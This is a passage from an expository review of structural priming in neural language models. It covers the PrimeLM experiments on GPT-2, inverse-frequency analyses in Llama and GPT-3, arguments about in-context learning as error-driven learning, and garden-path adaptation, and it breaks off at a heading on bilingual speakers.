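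The networks showed no sign of having learned the rules that make some of these sentences unacceptable. For two of the proposed rules, sentences that obeyed the rule and sentences that broke it primed each other more than they primed their own kind. The positive result also needs another control, because shuffled sentences control for shared words but not for shared sequences such as "what did", which an n-gram model could learn. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) provides more direct evidence from newer models, whose internal representations of different filler-gap constructions overlapped substantially.

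### Weight updates and implicit learning

Fine-tuning works much like the implicit-learning model of human priming in Chang, Dell and Bock's *Becoming syntactic* (2006). Their published code restores the trained weights before each trial. It then trains the model on one prime in the same way the model learned the language, updating the weights once, and presents the target. The model also learns from any sentences between the prime and the target.

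Prasad and colleagues primed LSTMs with 20 sentences that shared a structure, while Bock used single primes. Their method is closer to human experiments on cumulative priming, where people meet a structure many times. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a newer model on single sentences. LSTMs also receive only words, whereas Chang and colleagues' model receives a representation of the meaning it has to express, so it can choose between two forms for the same event.

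The learning rate is another difficulty. Van Schijndel and Linzen tried values from 0.002 to 200. Adaptation worked best at about 2, and at 200 perplexity rose into the billions. Higher rates harmed adaptation to syntax more than adaptation to vocabulary, so the relative strength of the two depends partly on the rate the researchers choose. Without an independent estimate of how fast people learn from a sentence, matching the size of a human priming effect is weak evidence that the model adapts as people do.

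Networks may also forget too slowly. Van Schijndel and Linzen adapted their LSTM to 1,000 sentences from one genre and then to 1,000 from another. It still predicted the first genre much better than it had before any adaptation. This fits the lasting part of human priming, but not the short-lived lexical boost. An LSTM's hidden state might produce the boost, while changes to its weights produce the lasting part. Van Schijndel and Linzen warn against separating priming from adaptation in this way, because Bock and Griffin found evidence that priming can persist.

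## Priming transformers through the context window

Researchers can also prime a model without changing its weights. They put the prime before the target in the model's input and measure the probability the model assigns to the target. This takes much less computation than fine-tuning the model on each prime, so researchers can test far more pairs of sentences. Sinclair and colleagues tested transformers this way on about 1.3 million pairs.

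### Two primes and one target

Take the PO dative "The guest threw the pot to the lady" as the target. The matching prime is "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker". The non-matching prime, "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken", describes the same event with the same nouns and verb, but as a DO dative. The model reads one of the primes, a full stop and then the target. Researchers calculate the target's log probability after each prime and subtract:

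priming effect(X) = log P(target X | prime X) − log P(target X | prime Y)

X is the target's structure and Y is the alternative. Suppose the target's log probability is −40 after the matching prime and −42 after the non-matching one. The priming effect is then 2, so with natural logarithms the target is e², or about 7.4, times as probable after the matching prime. The effect is also how much lower the target's surprisal is after the matching prime than after the non-matching one. Sinclair and colleagues average the effect over ten pairs of primes for each target.

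Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen had to correct for the initial surprisal of their targets. Their correction assumed a linear relationship, which Sinclair and colleagues did not find in their own data. Comparing the same target after two different primes makes the correction unnecessary.

### Comparing the measure with human choices

Psychologists usually measure priming in production by how much a prime changes the odds of choosing one form over the other. Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, give the example of speakers who use the passive 34 per cent of the time after a passive prime and 20 per cent after an active one. The odds of a passive are then 0.34/0.66 and 0.20/0.80, and the difference between their logarithms is 0.72. Across 73 papers, priming multiplied the odds by 1.67 on average when prime and target shared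 no important words, and by 3.26 when they did. A form that people would otherwise use half of the time would rise to 63 per cent without shared words and 77 per cent with them.

Sinclair and colleagues consider their scores directly comparable with these log odds ratios, because the two formulas give almost the same result for very small probabilities. The sentences in their experiments have an average probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. But a speaker in a priming experiment chooses between two forms, while a model divides its probability among all possible sentences. The closest equivalent to the speaker's choice is the model's preference for the PO version of a target over its DO version:

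log odds of PO = log P(PO target) − log P(DO target)

Subtracting the value after a DO prime from the value after a PO prime gives the sum of the two priming effects:

change in log odds = priming effect(PO) + priming effect(DO)

The sum can be positive even if one effect is negative. Suppose the priming effect is 2 for passive targets and −0.5 for active ones. A passive prime then makes both kinds of target more probable than an active prime does, but the increase is larger for passives. The odds of a passive over an active rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, which would count as priming in a picture-description experiment.

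Sinclair and colleagues would call this result biased and would not count it as evidence of structural priming. They look for a positive effect on both structures, or a positive effect on one and an effect near zero on the other. This test is stricter than the one used with people. If speakers use only two forms, their shares add up to 100 per cent, so if PO datives are more common after PO primes than after DO primes, DO datives must also be more common after DO primes than after PO primes.

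### The PrimeLM sentences

Sinclair and colleagues built PrimeLM, a collection of dative (PO and DO) and transitive (active and passive) sentences. They filled templates such as "article, noun, verb, article, noun, preposition, article, noun" with 119 nouns, 48 transitive verbs and 16 dative verbs, all among the 5,000 most common English words. Labels for each verb specified which kinds of noun it could take, so that people could wash objects but objects could not wash people. Three native speakers checked a sample of sentences for each verb. For each of the four structures, most experimental conditions have 1,500 targets with ten primes each, giving 15,000 pairs.

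In the core condition, prime and target share as few words as possible. One uses "a" or "an" and the other uses "the", and they share no nouns or verbs. When both are PO sentences, one uses "for" and the other "to", as in "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" followed by "The professor sent the tea to the band". Sinclair and colleagues also excluded pairs with associated words, such as words that people tend to give in response to each other in word-association tests.

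Word overlap was harder to control in passives because they all need "by". Sinclair and colleagues varied the auxiliary instead, as in "The beer was purchased by the nurse" followed by "An engine is wrapped by a colonel". The passive prime still shares "by" with the target, while the active prime does not, so repetition of "by" could produce part of the priming effect on passives.

### Which models showed priming

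The study tested 11 transformers. These were four sizes of GPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2, three sizes of DialoGPT (GPT-2 with further training on dialogue) and three sizes of GPT-Neo, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. Most showed some priming for most structures in the core condition, but only the two largest versions of GPT-2 had positive effects on all four structures. The smaller versions had positive effects on actives and passives, but only on the DO form of datives. The smallest DialoGPT had a large positive effect on passives and a negative one on actives.

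Larger models did not show stronger priming overall. In GPT-2, the effects became more balanced as model size increased. In DialoGPT, they became more balanced for transitives but more biased towards the double-object form for datives.

Sinclair and colleagues ran the remaining experiments on GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters. In the core condition, the model gave the target a higher probability after the matching prime in 60.5 per cent of cases for actives, 81.0 for passives, 65.4 for PO datives and 72.1 for DO datives. If structure made no difference, we would expect about 50 per cent. Passives scored highest, but they were also the only targets that shared a function word signalling the structure with the matching prime. The dative scores are better evidence of abstract structure, since prime and target had no words in common.

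Sinclair and colleagues also tested the two LSTMs from Michaelov and Bergen's N400 study and found no notable priming. They attribute this to the training text, whose sentences were in random order, so the networks could not learn how one sentence affects the next. Yet van Schijndel and Linzen had made the smaller of these LSTMs adapt by updating its weights. A network can therefore show priming when its weights are updated but not when the prime is only in its context.

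Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, reports biased priming effects in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and suggests that these models may rely less on the prime because they have access to the target's words on both sides of the masked one. For example, if the masked word is the "to" of a prepositional-object (PO) dative, the words around it already show which structure the sentence has.

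### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The table summarises how each change to the core condition affected priming in GPT-2 large, and what psychologists have found in people. The examples are all active sentences, but Sinclair and colleagues made the same changes for the other structures.

| Change | Example of prime and target | GPT-2 large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs similar in meaning | The chief struck the mayor. A bishop beat a kid. | Stronger, but less so for PO | Stronger |
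| Nouns similar in meaning | An actor broke a glass. The actress wrapped the bottle. | Stronger, but less so for PO | Stronger |
| Same nouns | The king smelled the wine. A king drank a wine. | Stronger | Stronger |
| Same verb | A father used a computer. The woman used the iron. | Stronger than with the same nouns | Much stronger |
| Same function words | The soldier wanted the tea. The manager carried the book. | Stronger, with the largest increase of all for active and DO | No clear dependence |
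| Senseless prime | A meal drank a telephone. The hero followed the physician. | Weaker for passive and DO, negative for active and PO | About the same |
| Longer noun phrases | A lady with a red bag chased a minister. The child purchased the juice. | Positive, but sometimes weaker | About the same |
| More primes | Up to five active sentences before the target | Stronger with each prime | Stronger |
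| Prime further back | Up to three short sentences between prime and target | Weaker, especially for datives | Fades slowly |

Similar meanings and repeated verbs affect priming in the same direction as in people. Repeating the verb had a larger effect than repeating all the nouns, as we would expect if the verb is closely tied to the structure of its sentence. But the increase for PO datives is not purely an effect of repeating the verb, because PrimeLM assigns each dative verb one preposition, so a PO prime and target with the same verb also share "to" or "for".

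Similar verbs increased priming about as much as similar nouns did. Making all the content words similar added little more, except for double-object datives. This comparison is less certain, because only 228 transitive pairs and 1,648 dative pairs had similar content words throughout.

### Copying words

Both primes contain the same nouns and verb, so if the target repeats "chicken" from one prime, the word is in the other prime too. A general tendency to repeat recent words would therefore largely cancel out in the subtraction. But a model could still predict "chicken" more strongly when the word had the same position in the prime as in the target.

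Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) later studied larger models in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* They found that repeating nouns increased the priming effect only at the repeated nouns. If the repetition had strengthened the models' representation of the whole structure, we would expect the effect to increase at the other words too.

GPT-2 large differs most clearly from people in its response to repeated function words. Bock's experiments showed that human priming does not need a repeated preposition. The model also showed priming without one, but repeating function words greatly increased the effect. For active and DO sentences, which have no preposition to repeat, the increase was even larger than for a repeated verb. The repeated words in these sentences are mainly articles, so the model may be following a frame such as "the … the … the …" and filling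 the gaps with new words.

The core results show that priming does not require copying, but it was strongest when the prime and target were identical. The effect was 2.5 for actives, 7.2 for passives, 9.2 for PO datives and 10.1 for DO datives. An effect of 10.1 means that the DO target was about 24,000 times as probable after an exact copy of itself as after the PO version of the same sentence. Sinclair and colleagues treat these values as a ceiling, and no condition in which the prime and target shared only some words reached it.

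### Copying sequences of word types

In the core condition, a matching prime and target have the same sequence of parts of speech, so a model that had learned only that such sequences tend to recur would also show a positive effect. It might assign a higher probability to a preposition after "The professor sent the tea" because one followed "A pilot bought a pie", without representing "the tea" and "to the band" as units.

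Sinclair and colleagues tested this by lengthening one noun phrase in the prime, the target or each of them. They added adjectives, "with" or "from" phrases, or both. When they lengthened a noun phrase in both sentences, they gave the two phrases different structures. If the model represents a PO dative as a verb followed by a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, the length of the noun phrase should not affect priming.

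The priming effect remained positive in every case but was sometimes smaller. A longer noun phrase in the prime clearly reduced priming for passives but not for actives. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that the repeated simple sequence produced part of the core effect, and that the rest suggests some hierarchical structure.

The evidence for hierarchy is fairly weak, because the added words often leave the verb and what follows it unchanged. If "A pilot" becomes "A pilot from Cuba", the rest of the sentence is still "bought a pie for an attorney", so a model that relied only on the few words after the verb would still show priming. A harder test would use only pairs in which the extra words come between the verb and the second noun phrase, as in "bought a pie from Cuba for an attorney".

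PrimeLM also lacks some of the controls that psychologists developed for human priming, such as "Susan brought a book to study". This sentence does not prime PO datives in people. If it did so in a model, that would probably be because of its surface sequence. Sinclair and colleagues use the term "structural priming" partly because it can include the order of parts of speech or event roles, so their main claim does not depend on hierarchical syntax.

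### Senseless primes

People show priming even after sentences that make no sense. Iva Ivanova and colleagues found effects of similar size after normal sentences and after anomalous ones such as "The waitress brunks the book to the monk", which contains an invented verb. Sinclair and colleagues tested GPT-2 large with senseless primes made of real words, such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate". The priming effect became negative for active and prepositional-object targets, and shrank but stayed positive for passive and double-object targets.

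This is the most important difference from the human results. If the model represented structure independently of meaning, a senseless prime should work as well as a sensible one. But the result also counts against the idea that the model only copies sequences of parts of speech, because both kinds of prime have the same sequence.

One possible explanation is that the model uses the order of people and things. In a sensible PO dative, a thing usually comes straight after the verb and a person comes later, while a DO dative has the opposite order. Random nouns remove this pattern. The model may have learned to predict that an order such as "thing, then person" will recur. This is close to the event-role explanation that psychologists have tried to rule out in people.

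However, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair found the most consistent priming at the word after the target's second noun, where a PO dative has its preposition and a DO dative has another article. If the order of people and things were the main cause of this priming, we would expect a consistent effect at the second noun itself. A direct test of this explanation would use datives in which both nouns after the verb refer to people, such as "The agency sent a nurse to the widow".

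Senseless primes may have had a structural influence despite the negative effects. They could shift the model's preference toward the prime's structure if the positive effect on DO targets were larger than the negative effect on PO targets. Adding the two effects, separately for senseless and sensible primes, would allow a fairer comparison with people.

### Several primes

When Sinclair and colleagues put one to five matching primes before the target, priming grew with each additional prime. People also show stronger priming after several sentences with the same structure. Sinclair and colleagues compare the increase to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its input. They consider it strong evidence that the models encode structural information, because structure is the main thing the primes have in common.

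But the calculation compares several matching primes with a single non-matching one:

effect of n primes = log P(target X | n primes X) − log P(target X | one prime Y)

Five short sentences from the same templates could make another such sentence more probable, whatever their structure. After them, a simple statement about a nurse or a king would be more likely than a news report or a line of computer code. Sinclair and colleagues kept one non-matching prime as the baseline to compare results for different numbers of matching primes. Using five non-matching primes as the baseline for five matching ones would remove the effect of style.

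*Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) gives better evidence that the kind of sentence matters. It measured how often models gave an acceptable sentence a higher probability than an unacceptable one, after contexts of different lengths. Acceptable sentences from the same grammatical test raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and unacceptable ones lowered it sharply. Sentences from other grammatical tests had less influence, and unrelated Wikipedia text had almost none, so extra text alone does not produce the effect. But sentences from one test may also share function words and short word sequences, so the result does not show that the models responded to abstract syntax.

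### Intervening sentences

To test the effect of distance, Sinclair and colleagues put the prime and three other sentences before the target, and varied the prime's position. The other sentences were short, such as "You might come" and "He did remain", and shared no words with the prime or target. This kept the total amount of text about the same at every distance. Priming was strongest when the prime came immediately before the target. With three sentences in between, it was still fairly strong for actives and passives but had fallen drastically for datives.

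Sinclair and colleagues consider this similar to human priming, which tends to weaken when other material intervenes. But the drop for datives is hard to reconcile with Bock and Griffin's second experiment, in which dative priming was almost as strong after ten intervening sentences as after none. Mahowald and colleagues also found that human priming fades fairly slowly, although the extra effect of shared words fades quickly. The model's results for datives look more like the rapid decay that some researchers have found in written sentence completion.

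The baseline is a problem here too, because it was again a single non-matching prime immediately before the target, with no other sentences. A prime such as "A king killed a mayor" resembles the target in style more than "You might come" does, so it could raise the target's probability more when it is nearby, even if its structure does not match. To measure how structural priming fades, researchers would have to compare matching and non-matching primes placed equally far from the target, at each distance.

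### The prime as a memory

The prime stays in a transformer's input word for word and does not fade as activation does in people, although Sinclair and colleagues liken their method to residual activation. If the effect weakens with distance, either the model has learned to give nearby text more weight or the intervening sentences compete with the prime.

*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) contrasts such exact memory with people's tendency to keep only a "good-enough" version of what they have read. It suggests that relying too much on exact wording may be one reason transformers often generate repetitive text. Oh and Linzen likewise see this kind of memory as exceeding people's. A model can therefore reuse details of a prime that a person would already have forgotten, such as which article came before each noun.

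The context method is also a poor match for implicit learning. If researchers remove the prime from the input, its influence disappears, because the prime did not change the model's weights. People with amnesia, by contrast, still show priming after they have forgotten the prime sentence.

A model could also learn to show priming from patterns in its training text. People tend to reuse structures when they write, partly because of priming, so a model can predict their writing better by giving recently used structures a higher probability. It would then reproduce an effect of human priming through a different cause. LSTMs trained on shuffled sentences showed no priming, which fits this explanation, although those networks also differ from transformers in design.

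In people, the lexical boost fades faster than the rest of priming. Sinclair and colleagues varied distance only for pairs without shared content words, so their results do not show whether the same is true of transformers. A more revealing test of memory would vary the distance between primes and targets that share a verb. The boost might last much longer in a transformer than in people, because the exact verb remains in the model's input.

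## Do less expected primes have larger effects?

Less expected primes tend to have larger effects in people. Many psychologists treat this inverse frequency effect as evidence that priming is a form of learning from prediction error. The standard activation account doesn't predict the effect, because under that account a structure leaves the same activation however surprising it was.

The evidence that less expected primes have larger effects in people is fairly broad, but not every study finds this. Reitter, Keller and Moore (2011), in *A Computational Cognitive Model of Syntactic Priming*, list experiments and studies of natural language that found the effect. Fazekas, Sala and Pine (2024), in *Prime Surprisal as a Tool for Assessing Error-Based Learning Theories*, describe it as a promising way to test theories that had been difficult to test. But *A Comprehensive Examination of Prediction-Based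 Error* (2024), which followed English-speaking children over time, did not find the effect at any age, although the children did show priming.

### Surprisal and verb preference in eight models

Jumelet and colleagues looked for the effect in PrimeLM's datives. They tested GPT-2 large, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, and four versions of these last three that were trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations. Like Sinclair and colleagues, they compared the log probability of a target after a matching prime with its log probability after a non-matching one.

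Only 26 to 38 per cent of the sentences showed a positive effect for both PO and DO targets. A large effect for one form usually went with a small or negative effect for the other, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77. This is partly because both forms start with the same words, such as "The girl gave the" in "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball". If a DO prime makes those shared words more probable than a PO prime does, the difference increases the DO effect and reduces the PO effect by the same amount.

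Jumelet and colleagues therefore calculated the effect for each word and left out the shared beginning. In the chat version of Llama 2, this weakened the correlation from −0.76 to −0.52. Without shared words, priming was most consistent just after the second noun ("ball" or "boy"). When the two sentences shared a verb, priming also appeared at that noun. In that case, the models seemed to predict a person after the verb if the prime was a DO dative, and a thing if it was a PO dative.

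To find out which properties of the sentences predicted priming, Jumelet and colleagues fitted one regression for PO targets and one for DO targets, using 30,000 items. The table gives some of the coefficients. The last column adds the two effects to give the change in the log odds of one form over the other. The first three rows show the effects of an increase of one standard deviation.

| Factor | PO priming | DO priming | Sum |
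|---|---|---|---|
| More surprising PO prime | +0.39 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| More surprising DO prime | −0.26 | +0.42 | +0.16 |
| Prime verb with a stronger PO preference | −0.13 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Same verb in prime and target | +1.49 | +1.54 | +3.03 |
| Same articles | +1.01 | +1.67 | +2.68 |
| Same preposition | +1.03 | +0.24 | +1.27 |

Shared words had the largest coefficients, but all the factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming. Jumelet and colleagues still see the inverse frequency effect in the first three rows, because more surprising PO primes increased PO priming more, and verbs that prefer the PO form increased DO priming.

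The negative numbers in those rows are a problem for this interpretation. If a model learned from its error, a surprising PO prime should push it harder towards PO targets and away from DO targets. Both priming effects should then grow, because each compares the same target after a PO and a DO prime. Instead, the DO effect shrank by 0.33, so a surprising PO prime must also have made DO targets more probable. Most of the effect of surprisal therefore favours neither structure. Perhaps an odd sentence makes other odd sentences more likely, whatever their form. The remainder, in the last column, has the right sign but is small, and it is only approximate because it adds coefficients from two regressions.

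People usually show stronger priming for PO datives, but these models showed stronger priming for DO datives. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that verb preferences may explain this difference. The models assigned the PO form a higher probability for most verbs, so a DO prime was usually more surprising. No model's ranking of verbs by preference correlated significantly with the human ranking, so a test of whether less expected primes have larger effects in a model has to use that model's own probabilities.

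### Twenty-two verbs and two predicted slopes

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used a measure that ignores any increase common to both forms. They first calculated each verb's PO bias from pairs of sentences that describe the same event:

PO bias = average of P(PO sentence) / [P(PO sentence) + P(DO sentence)]

If a PO sentence has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and its DO version 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, the ratio is 0.25. After a prime, they calculated the same ratio for target sentences with other verbs:

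primed PO preference = average of P(PO target | prime) / [P(PO target | prime) + P(DO target | prime)]

A prime that doubles the probability of both targets leaves this ratio unchanged. The choice of scale can also change which structure shows the larger priming effect. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, found that in generated text DO datives increased more relative to their baseline, while the more common PO datives increased more in absolute terms.

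Zhou and colleagues adapted PrimeLM's datives to make 92,400 prime-target pairs with 22 prime verbs. The prime and target in each pair shared no words. In a second set of the same size, the recipient was a pronoun such as "him", because pronouns are the most common recipients in DO datives on the web.

For each prime verb, they plotted the primed PO preference against the verb's PO bias. The inverse frequency effect predicts that the preference falls as the bias increases, after both DO and PO primes. A DO prime is more surprising if its verb usually takes the PO form, so it should push the model further towards DO. A PO prime with the same verb is less surprising, so it should push the model less towards PO. If the verb's usual structure simply carried over to the next sentence, the preference would rise with the bias after both kinds of prime.

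As a check, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on single primes, with ten passes over each. Fine-tuning changes the weights according to the prediction error, so less expected primes should have larger effects. Both slopes were negative, but only the slope after DO primes was reliably below zero. A method known to learn from error can therefore fail this test for one of the two prime types.

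They then put the prime in the context of seven transformers. An asterisk marks slopes whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | PO prime, pronouns | DO prime, pronouns | PO prime, no pronouns | DO prime, no pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 | −0.007 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.013 | −0.026 | −0.023 | −0.035 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.020 |
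| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086* | −0.026 | −0.111 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −0.012 | −0.095* | −0.013 | −0.102 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059* | −0.099* | −0.066 | −0.177 |
| GPT-3 | −0.078* | −0.078* | −0.064 | −0.145 |

All seven models showed ordinary priming, but GPT-2 showed no inverse frequency effect at any size. Zhou and colleagues also tried LSTMs from Gulordava and colleagues, but found no evidence of priming when the prime was in the context, so they could not test these networks for the inverse frequency effect.

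A slope of −0.099 means that the PO preference would fall by about 10 percentage points between a verb that never takes the PO form and one that always does. In the same model, the fitted PO preference at a bias of zero was 43 per cent after a PO prime and 26 per cent after a DO prime, a difference of 17 points. The verb's bias can therefore change the PO preference by more than half as much as the prime's structure does.

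However, the design may exaggerate the slopes. Prime and target never share a verb, so the targets that follow a verb with a strong PO bias exclude that verb and lean slightly more towards DO. If all 22 verbs occur equally often, this would produce a slope of roughly −1/21, or −0.048, even without priming. The confidence intervals for GPT-3 and both 7B models include that value. Only the interval for Llama 2 13B after DO primes is clearly beyond it, at −0.134 to −0.063. GPT-2's slopes were close to zero under the same design, so it does seem to differ from the larger models. Subtracting each target's preference without a prime from its preference after one would remove the problem.

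Zhou and colleagues suggest that the effect is clearer with pronouns because models have seen more datives of that kind. A simpler explanation may be that the slopes are harder to estimate without pronouns. When the recipient was not a pronoun, GPT-3 strongly preferred the PO form for almost all verbs, and it is hard to estimate a slope across verbs with such similar biases. After DO primes, the slopes of the four larger models were steeper without pronouns, but also much less certain. For Llama 2 13B and GPT-3, the published p-values for these slopes are 0.026 and 0.016, although the published confidence intervals include zero.

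### The argument about in-context learning

Zhou and colleagues use these results to argue that in-context learning is a form of error-driven learning. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Only learning from prediction error produces the inverse frequency effect.
2. When a prime in the context changes a model's predictions, this is in-context learning.
3. Large models show the inverse frequency effect when the prime is in their context.
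4. In-context learning, at least in this case, therefore involves an error signal that the model computes implicitly while reading the prime.

The second premise relies on a broad definition of in-context learning. Researchers usually study in-context learning with questions and answers, such as several countries followed by their capitals. Here the "task" is to continue with another sentence of the same form. Zhou and colleagues defend this definition by citing evidence that models learn to use examples partly from parallel phrases in their training text. The definition is reasonable, but a result about datives may not apply to arithmetic or translation. Zhou and colleagues propose looking for the same effect in other tasks.

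They also expected the effect to grow with model size, because larger models are generally better at in-context learning. The results only roughly fit this prediction. GPT-3 had a shallower slope than Llama 2 13B after DO primes, although it is more than ten times as large. GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 were also trained on different data, so size may not be the reason they differ.

An error signal could arise through different mechanisms in models and people, just as two thermostats with different parts can respond to the same difference in temperature. The argument does not require a shared mechanism, and Zhou and colleagues say they do not assume one.

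### Learners without an error signal

Zhou and colleagues take the first premise from psycholinguistics without testing it. Several models of human priming show that the premise is too strong.

Reitter and colleagues built their model in ACT-R, a general theory of human memory that researchers can run as a computer program. In ACT-R, a structure's activation grows with the logarithm of its past use, so one more use raises the activation of a rare structure more than that of a common one. If we ignore forgetting, an eleventh use raises activation by ln(11/10), or 0.095, while a hundred-and-first raises it by only 0.010. The model reproduces the inverse frequency effect without comparing a prediction with an outcome, so some activation accounts can explain the effect, even though the standard one cannot.

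A learner that only counts would show the effect too. Suppose it has met 8 PO and 2 DO datives, and uses these proportions as its expectations. One more PO dative raises its expectation of PO from 8/10 to 9/11, or by 1.8 percentage points. One more DO dative raises its expectation of DO from 2/10 to 3/11, or by 7.3 points. In general, if a structure made up a share p of n earlier sentences, meeting it again changes the expectation by

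(1 − p) / (n + 1)

The quantity 1 − p is the prediction error, yet the learner never calculated it. It just added one to a count.

Xu and Futrell (2024), in *A hierarchical Bayesian model for syntactic priming*, developed this idea into a fuller model, with expectations for each verb and a general expectation that connects them. They gave it 100 datives, with frequencies based on the British National Corpus, and then a prime. The model produced the inverse frequency effect and a lexical boost that faded faster than the rest of priming. Some of the boost always remained in the model, though it can disappear completely in people.

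Whether the first premise is true therefore depends on what "error-driven" means. If it means that the learner computes an error and uses it, the premise is false, because counting also produces the effect. If it means only that less expected input causes a larger change, the premise is true by definition, and the conclusion restates the result.

A language model could have learned the inverse frequency effect from human writing, just as it could have learned priming. Jumelet and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training models on text whose statistics researchers control.

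Learning such a pattern makes statistical sense, because an unusual choice reveals more about the writer. Suppose half of all writers use the PO form 10 per cent of the time with "give" and 80 per cent with "return", and the other half use it 40 per cent of the time with "give" and 95 per cent with "return". A PO dative with "give" raises the probability that the writer belongs to the second group from 50 to 80 per cent. A PO dative with "return" raises it only to 54 per cent. A model that made this inference would adjust more after the surprising prime. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) interprets in-context learning for classification tasks similarly, as a series of Bayesian updates in which more surprising labels cause larger shifts.

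### From behaviour to an internal signal

Mathematical work on transformers might seem to support Zhou and colleagues. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that adding context to a transformer block has the same effect on its output as removing the context and changing the block's weights. The basic idea takes one line of algebra. Let x be the input to a set of weights W without the context, and x + c the input with it. Then

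W(x + c) = [W + (Wc)xᵀ / (xᵀx)] x

The term added to W is an implicit weight update. The model's weights don't change, but its output is the same as if they had been updated this way. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended this result to later blocks and to every position in the text, and checked it on simple linear regression tasks.

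This equivalence alone cannot show that a model learns from error, because the algebra works for any c. It would also apply to GPT-2, which showed no inverse frequency effect. The equation does not determine whether the implicit update is larger after a less expected prime, which is what matters here.

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) followed up their earlier priming study by looking for an error signal inside Llama models. They gave the models series of dative sentences with the same verb and structure, recorded the internal activations at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged them over ten series. They then added this average, called a steering vector, to the activations at the verb of a new sentence that had no prime before it.

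From layer 15 of Llama 2 13B onwards, vectors from PO datives increased the preference for PO targets and vectors from DO datives reduced it, as in ordinary priming. But the slopes were positive, meaning that verbs that usually take the PO form pushed targets further towards PO. This is the opposite of the inverse frequency effect.

For each vector, Zhou and colleagues also defined a signed error:

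error = PO bias of the verb − s

where s is 1 for a PO prime and 0 for a DO prime. A simple regression could estimate this error from the vectors, even for verbs it had not been fitted to, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. When they edited the vectors to change the estimated error, the preference for PO or DO targets shifted as error-driven learning predicts. They conclude that the information is present in the vectors but that adding the vectors to a new sentence does not put it to use.

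The correlation is less impressive than it looks. The error is always negative for PO primes and positive for DO primes, so it mostly reflects the prime's structure, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If they calculated the correlation over all 44 combinations of verb and structure, an estimate based only on structure would reach 0.87.

The missing inverse frequency effect may also come from how they made the vectors. They recorded the activations at a verb that repeated the prime verb, so each vector would contain that verb's own preferences. Adding the vector for "give" to a sentence with "send" may make the model treat "send" a little more like "give", which would produce a positive slope. Vectors from a different verb, or from a later word in the sentence, might give another result. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the original models had an error signal.

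### Primes that turn out to mean something else

With ordinary datives, activation and learning from error both predict that a prime makes its structure more likely afterwards, and they differ only in the size of the increase. Garden-path sentences allow a sharper test, because the reader first builds one structure and then has to replace it. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be the object of "hunted" until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. Lingering activation should make the object reading more likely in the next sentence, whereas learning from the error at "ran" should make it less likely.

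*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested 24 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters and found both effects. One measure was whether a model preferred "While the nurse washed the baby," to "While the nurse washed, the baby". Both contain the same words, but the baby is the object of "washed" only in the first. Another measure was the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", which is high if the model took the baby as the object. Ding also used primes with a comma, and primes with verbs such as "slept", which cannot take an object, to separate the effect of the object reading from the effects of a missing comma or a particular verb.

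On the first measure, the garden-path prime roughly doubled the odds of the object reading, averaged over 22 models. Its effect was about three quarters as large as that of a prime in which the deer really was the object. The garden-path prime had a larger effect when the model had assigned a higher probability to an object, as activation would predict.

The second measure showed signs of learning from error. In 21 of the 22 models, the more surprising "ran" was, the less the prime led the model to expect an object in the next garden path. Ding then kept the beginning of each prime and changed only how it continued. In the three tested models that had shown this relationship, a more surprising continuation again led to more adaptation. This is better evidence than a comparison of different verbs, because the model had built the same object reading each time.

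Ding also replaced the models' activations for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma. On average, only about 37 per cent of the effect on the object reading remained, and almost none remained in the two largest models. Replacing the activations for "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. So the abandoned reading persists in the activations for "the deer", which the model computes before it reaches "ran" and cannot revise afterwards.

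These results support a mixture of the two accounts for models, as many psychologists propose for people. They don't show that an error signal causes the adaptation, since a model that inferred the writer's habits would also adjust more after a surprising "ran". The adaptation is also not general, since it did not appear with sentences such as "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", where "the solution" also looks like an object at first.

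Ding proposes the same experiment for people, with sentences that begin identically but vary in how surprising their continuations are. If priming comes only from lingering activation, the continuation should make no difference to how people read the next garden path. If people learn from error, a more surprising continuation should make the next garden path easier to read.

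## Priming from one language to another

Nearly all the priming results so far come from English primes and targets, which often share function words such as "by". Repeating such words greatly increased priming in GPT-2 large. A prime in another language largely removes this overlap. The Spanish passive "El camión es perseguido por el taxi" means "The truck is chased by the taxi", and the two sentences share only the word "taxi". In an experiment, the target also describes a different event, so prime and target usually share no words. If a Spanish passive still makes an English passive more likely, the cause must be more general than the words of either language. But it might not be abstract syntax, because the two passives also have the same word order throughout.

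### Bilingual speakers

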